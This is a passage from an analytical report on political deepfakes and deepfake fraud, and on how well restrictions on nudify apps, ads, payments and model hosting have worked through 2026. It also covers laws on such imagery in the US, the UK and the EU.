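The clips were real, so the study doesn't show what effect a flawed fake would have. In *Political Deepfakes are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fabricated scandal videos, which convinced nearly half of a representative American sample that the events had happened. The videos were about as convincing as the same invented scandals presented in a written headline or a sound recording.

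Any advantage that video has over text therefore seems to lie in convincing people that something happened, much more than in changing what they think of a candidate. This helps explain why fraud and politics differ. The Arup employee only had to decide whether the request really came from the chief financial officer, and the video convinced them that it did. A Texan deciding between Paxton and Talarico had many other reasons to prefer one of them, and knew that each side's ads were meant to persuade.

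### Whether fakes were ever the scarce input

Sceptics accept that the tools have spread but deny that a shortage of fakes had been limiting deception. In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), Britt Paris and Joan Donovan placed AI fakes at one end of a long range of methods that also includes lookalikes and cheap fakes. The simpler methods already worked, as the slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi had just shown. They also argued that whether footage counts as evidence depends on who has the power to interpret it, so better detection software would not solve the problem.

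In *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* (2020), Tim Hwang concluded that crude fakes made with ready-made tools would become more common, but that detection software could largely contain them. He also concluded that fakes tailored by skilled operators to one target would be more dangerous. The Arup case fits this second conclusion well. The first has held up poorly, because the output of ready-made tools is no longer crude and detectors trained on older fakes do much worse on new ones.

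Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from their 78 cases that demand limits political misinformation more than supply does. They cite the News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in false claims about the 2024 election. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that most people get their political news from sources they already know, and that false content was plentiful long before AI. They argue that the regular audience for false content is small and mostly shares its politics, so producing more of it changes few minds.

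Their opponents make three replies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One change is that people can make fakes in greater volume. A cheap fake requires suitable real footage, but a generator can supply a new clip for every audience every day. *Sources and Response to Scams* by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gives an example from Canada's 2025 federal election.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy tracked a network of Facebook pages that advertised deepfaked political content to Canadians. Within a week, the number of pages it had identified grew from just over 40 to 83. Nearly 40% of the advertisers disclosed no location, and none said they were in Canada. The centre treats the network as a scam operation, and politicians' faces are good for attracting victims. Such a network buys ads to reach people, so it avoids the limit on attention that Simon and Altay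 describe, and it needs only a few of those people to hand over money.

The 2026 evidence therefore leans against the sceptics on fraud against the public, although nobody has measured how much of the $632 million depended on fakes. It favours the sceptics on political persuasion, because the midterms greatly increased the supply of fakes and there is no sign that voters responded.

Another reply is that consumer tools make it easier to target people too minor to be worth a specialist's time. A national campaign could always manage a few hundred dollars and a willing actor, but needing them was an obstacle for someone with a private quarrel. In January 2024 a recording circulated in which the principal of a high school in Pikesville, Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and went on leave. Police found that the recording was an AI fake and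 charged the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating over his handling of school money. The athletic director later accepted a plea deal.

That fake was audio only, which is probably typical, because a secret recording doesn't need a picture. The case supports the reply, because cheap software let the faker do something that would otherwise have been difficult. How often this happens is unknown. Wired's database and the Wesleyan count would both miss most fakes of school principals, council candidates and shop owners. Fakes have at least moved down to party primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video, without disclosure, that showed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". A viewer could hardly mistake that for real footage, so it is caricature, like the Biden clip.

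Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real footage. Once the public knows that any video could be fabricated, a person caught on camera can claim that the video is fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron called the "liar's dividend." In August 2024, Trump said that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it.

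In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians could regain support by calling true stories about them fake. Participants read about real scandals or watched video of them, and some then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support among those who had read about the scandal but did little among those who had watched the video.

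Those experiments took place before video generators were good or well known, and viewers have since become more suspicious. In the Utah experiment, people who watched a genuine video were about as likely to call it a deepfake as people who watched a fake one. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, warned in October that voters may decide to believe nothing. If that happens, video will lose the advantage that Schiff and colleagues found, and a politician's denial may work as well against footage as it did against text.

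The 2026 evidence supports this reply's claim that viewers doubt real footage. It doesn't yet show that this doubt has helped anyone escape a true accusation. Repeating the five experiments with today's viewers would cost far less than one of the midterm ads and would test that directly.

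## Restricting access and checking whether it worked

Restrictions on fabrication tools bring back a requirement that the tools had removed, such as money or permission. This stops people who can't or won't meet the requirement, but it rarely makes a fake impossible. For example, a measure that stops a 14-year-old may not stop a hobbyist with a powerful graphics card.

Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology behind fake intimate images, from training data to payment processors. The seven control points below cover most of what governments and companies have tried. The effects listed are judgments about how each control point works, because nobody has measured them separately.

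| Control point | Requirement it raises | Curious teenager | Paying customer | Skilled hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model release: the developer keeps the weights private | Permission | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Model-hosting sites: no add-on models of real people | Source material, skill, time | Little effect | Little effect | Slows |
| Consumer services: refusals and age checks | Permission | Often stops | Sends to another service | No effect |
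| App stores: removals and search blocks | Time and skill to find a tool | Often stops | Slows | No effect |
| Advertising and search engines | Time and skill to find a tool | Often prevents the first attempt | Slows | No effect |
| Payments | Money | No effect while free attempts last | Often stops | No effect |
| Criminal law | Permission | Deters those who know the law | Deters, since payment can leave a record | Deters least, if anonymous |

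Withholding a model's weights affects all three groups because many websites for beginners run open-weight models. But the developer has to decide before publishing the weights, and withholding them achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model.

Consumer services could turn away many teenagers by checking ages, but few do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of the 181 nudify sites it studied were accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. Since July 2025, British rules have required sites that host pornography to verify ages, yet only two of the 163 did so. Another 61 only had a button for visitors to click to say they were adults, and 100 had no age check at all.

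The companies that deliver and host these websites could also act. One firm delivers the pages of about 58% of the 181 sites, and another hosts 16%. The institute doesn't suggest that either knows what these customers do. Operators can switch suppliers quickly, so pressure on one firm would probably interrupt a site without closing it.

### How to check a restriction

Companies usually report a crackdown by counting what they removed. That measures their effort, and the count can rise because the problem is growing. Four steps give a better answer:

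1. Choose the measure before the restriction begins. A good one describes access, for example whether a tester with a new phone, $10 and an hour can find a tool that undresses a picture of an AI-generated adult.
2. Record the level before and after, with several readings before. Restrictions tend to follow scandals, when use is unusually high, so some decline would happen anyway. Requests to Grok, for instance, were already falling when X blocked undressing edits.
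3. Look for displacement by taking the same measure wherever users might go next. If a ban costs one app 100,000 users and its rivals gain 60,000, the net reduction is 40,000.
4. Return after six months, when replacements have had time to appear.

A comparison group makes the result much more convincing. For example, if Apple changes a rule and Google doesn't, a fall in both stores probably has another cause.

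### The app stores in 2026

Several groups searched Apple's and Google's app stores during 2026, but they were documenting a problem, not evaluating a restriction, so what they measured varied between searches.

Tech Transparency Project found dozens of nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's app stores in January. Each company then removed more than two dozen, and some of the remaining apps got higher age ratings, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find such apps easily in March. After Tech Transparency Project searched again in April, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. By April, two apps from the January list had stopped producing nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini.

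When the institute repeated its March searches in June, the apps no longer came up. It concluded that both stores had taken action, but later checks made the crackdown look less successful.

In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to both companies about 13 apps, most of them presented as face-swapping tools. Eight were in Apple's store. Apple replied that it had removed three and was in contact with four others, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps from the App Store*.

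The most informative search was carried out in October for the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026). Staff created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in Apple's app store and two in Google's, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. They entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 results for each. Both stores blocked four of the most obvious terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. The accounts could still reach 135 apps that made nude or sexualised pictures, and each account could download dozens of them, with or without parental controls.

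All the blocked terms were among the seven that the group had used in April. Repeating the April search exactly would have returned nothing for four of the seven terms in Google's store and five in Apple's, suggesting that most of the problem had gone. If the blocks were already in place in June, they may explain what the institute saw then. Blocking a word helps because a teenager who types it and finds nothing has to think of another, but it also makes any measure that relies on that word unreliable.

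The count of 135 apps isn't evidence of growth since April either, because the October search was wider. The group looked at up to 70 results per store in April and, even with the blocks, up to 150 in Google's store and 135 in Apple's in October. The new search terms also covered general photo editors and video generators. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the tally, like the earlier counts, included apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

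Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from these apps, but Tech Transparency Project gives that sum as the apps' own revenue, of which the stores normally keep only a commission. Sherman is a campaign director at UltraViolet. According to EPIC (2026), UltraViolet's sister organisation led 55 groups that asked state attorneys general in May to take legal action against both companies.

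Apps that the companies removed from the stores kept working on the group's test phones, so removal stopped new users but not existing ones.

Three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company announced new rules. Apps must now prevent and remove fake intimate images, including those made with AI (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Developers who add a forbidden function after approval can lose their accounts as well as their apps.

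About two weeks later, WIRED and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, reported a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes apps that posed as language tutors, workout coaches and pet-photo editors to hide their purpose from the stores' reviewers. Apple replied that the apps had followed its rules at review and that the developers had changed them afterwards. *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive deepfake tools* (AppleInsider, 2026) says that Apple removed 19. The share of the network's App Store apps that Apple removed can't be calculated from these figures, because the 400 also include websites and apps in Google's store.

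The removals that began in January seem to have shifted activity from apps that advertised their purpose to this network of apps that concealed it, but only if most of the network appeared after that date. If the network is older, the earlier searches did not find it.

Apple's rules date from mid-October, so the six-month check falls in April 2027. The check should count any working app that a new account can reach within an hour through search, suggestions or advertisements. Testing only search results would miss apps reached through ads, and both stores showed the teenage accounts ads for nudify apps in October.

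The removals have made individual apps short-lived, and the stores have made the most obvious searches useless. But a 13-year-old could still get a tool in October, and these searches don't show whether fewer people use the tools.

### A closed forum and a ban on models

Reddit banned the original deepfakes forum, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. Ding and colleagues report that many members moved to MrDeepFakes, though a check of the Reddit forum that spring would have shown only that it was gone.

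MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. A notice on the site said that an essential service provider had withdrawn permanently and that data loss made it impossible to continue. The closure removed a searchable collection showing thousands of people, which benefited them even if copies survive elsewhere.

The effect of MrDeepFakes' closure on makers is much less clear. They lost a marketplace and a forum where experienced members taught beginners. Medeiros and colleagues started collecting posts in June 2025, the month after the closure, and found plenty of teaching on an anonymous message board and on Reddit. They have no data from before the closure, so they can't tell whether the closed forum's members had moved there. If the members had moved, this may have been bad for private people, because MrDeepFakes, unlike the message board, allowed only celebrities as targets.

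Also in May 2025, the site that hosted the 34,439 "Celebrity" models banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted the models and their downloads five months earlier, which provides an unusually good baseline for measuring the ban's effect. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had uploaded more than 5,000 models of real people to another hosting site. If all of them came from the first site, about 15% of the collection had moved within two months. Public counts miss the copies people keep on their own computers.

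The ban has probably made it harder for a newcomer to make a fake video of an actress, but it does little to protect their neighbour, because a video generator can make a fake from one photograph.

### Advertisements and payments

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to act against ads for nudify apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical ads aimed at British users between April and July that year, but because that period began before the promise and ended after it, the total doesn't show whether the promise had any effect. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted at least 4,431 ads since 4 December, some of which led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes. A later Indicator audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found more.

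These totals depend on how long and how well people searched, so they can't show whether Meta's promise reduced the number of ads. However, at least 5,909 of the ads in the later audit promoted web addresses or advertisers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Checking ads against those reports would have caught about half of them without any new detection technology.

*Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), a letter to Meta, cites 332 ads that Tech Transparency Project found on Facebook and Instagram. All contained apparent AI-made abuse imagery of children, and 182 led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them into sexual videos. The group reported 129 ads that were still running. Meta took at least a week to review them and replied that 73 broke none of its rules. Meta had said that many of the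 ads in an earlier report predated its new detection system, but Chiu writes that hundreds more ran after that report.

Ending display advertising entirely would have only a small direct effect on traffic to the largest nudify websites. Such ads brought the ten biggest sites 4.39 million of their 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, or 2.7%. Unpaid search results brought 40.3 million, so search engines could probably reduce traffic more than advertising platforms could. The comparison understates the role of ads, though, because someone who first came through an ad and later typed the address counts as a direct visitor. Ads can also reach teenagers who weren't looking for such a tool.

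State attorneys general have asked search engines and payment companies to act against deepfake pornography, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* calls on companies to commit to limiting it. Payment companies have real power over a business that wants to look respectable, as the ban on models of real people shows, but less over sites that already expect to lose their accounts.

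The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the names of ordinary card processors on dozens of the 181 nudify sites it studied, but it didn't test whether these payment options worked and saw no evidence that the processors knew. It then traced payments on 28 sites and found that apparent card purchases often went through a cryptocurrency intermediary. At least four of the 28 accepted a messaging app's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google, which ban nudify apps, therefore handle some of the money that pays for nudify sites.

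Payment restrictions hardly affect a teenager who wants one picture, because most sites offer a few free attempts. But the restrictions can reduce what an operator spends on finding customers. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commission to people who sent it traffic. To check whether a restriction worked, researchers could attempt an ordinary card purchase on a fixed list of sites before it starts, just afterwards and six months later.

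### The law in December 2026

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones. Mai and colleagues note that it doesn't cover making or possessing them. In April 2026 a man in Ohio pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the act.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. It helps victims who have found the image on a public platform, but not those who don't know that a classmate has a fake on his phone. It also doesn't restrict access to the tool that made the fake.

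In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent is an offence, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences covering tools that generate child abuse imagery or intimate images of adults. Acts of Parliament often take effect in stages, so prosecutors may not yet be able to use every provision.

The 2026 act also lets the government authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce illegal imagery. Without authorisation, researchers who check a tool's restrictions too thoroughly could commit the offence they are trying to prevent. The provision wasn't yet operating when Mai and colleagues wrote, and the United States has no equivalent.

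In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems made to produce child abuse imagery or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against such use. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to measure any effect.

American states use different tests to decide which tools to restrict. The test in Texas is the developer's intent, in Tennessee it is what the tool was designed for, and in Minnesota it is what the service does. Minnesota forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify an identifiable person, but exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill" from the user. In effect, the law bans services that let people do this without much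 skill and leaves ordinary editing software alone.

These differences matter for face-swapping apps that can make nudes but don't advertise it. A prosecutor in England would have to show what such an app was for, and one in Texas would have to show the developer's sole intent. Minnesota's law applies to what the app does, and the EU's would depend on whether the app's safeguards were reasonable. The Take It Down Act would apply only to a person who published the result and to the platform that carried it, not to the app.

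Civil lawsuits have closed some sites. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. The city attorney announced that ten sites had closed by June 2025 and that one company had accepted a permanent injunction and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The city had sued more operators by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

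In roughly the months around those closures, visits to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked rose 4%. Customers of the closed sites may have moved to others, though the figure would be much the same if the closed sites had been small. Operators are also hard to find. The institute identified 14 companies behind the sites, and none was registered in just one country with transparent ownership.

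### Whether open weights make restriction pointless

The main objection to all these measures is that the models are already public. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight video generator at home, where no store, payment company or regulator can refuse the request. Mai and colleagues add that a developer can ask people for contact details before a download but can't control what they do next. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, people appear to have used one open-weight generator to make most of the fake videos of private people.

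This argument is strong for skilled hobbyists, but other people behave differently. In the 2023 experiment at New York University, many novices failed to make a video even with a program chosen for them and a tutorial. People on the message board still ask strangers to make fakes for them, and thousands a day asked Grok when they only had to post a public reply.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the same division in the links people shared. Posts on X mostly led to commercial nudify sites, many of them through coordinated promotion, while posts on the message board and in Telegram channels led to open-source software and guides. The institute concluded that people use whichever route suits their technical ability and willingness to pay.

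A stronger form of the objection is that the easy route also depends on open weights. If a regulator closes one website, another operator can offer the same model on a new one within days. The model is free, but the operator still needs a web address, a host, and ways to find customers and collect money. The institute found at least 12 groups of addresses that seemed to have a common owner, which suggests that there are fewer operators than sites. Closing an operator's whole business would therefore remove several sites, while closing one address may only send visitors to another site with the same owner.

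Open weights limit what a restriction can achieve, and how much depends on whether the aim is fewer makers or fewer fakes. Suppose 90 people use websites and make two fakes each, while ten hobbyists run open-weight models and make 100 each. Turning away half the website users would stop 45% of the makers but prevent only 90 of the 1,180 fakes, or about 8%.

If each of those 45 people would have targeted a classmate or colleague, removing a beginners' app spares up to 45 people, which is a large success for a school. It would make little difference to a famous actress, because most fakes of her would come from the hobbyists. Reducing that part of the harm requires finding the few people who make the most fakes, and removing the app doesn't help with that.
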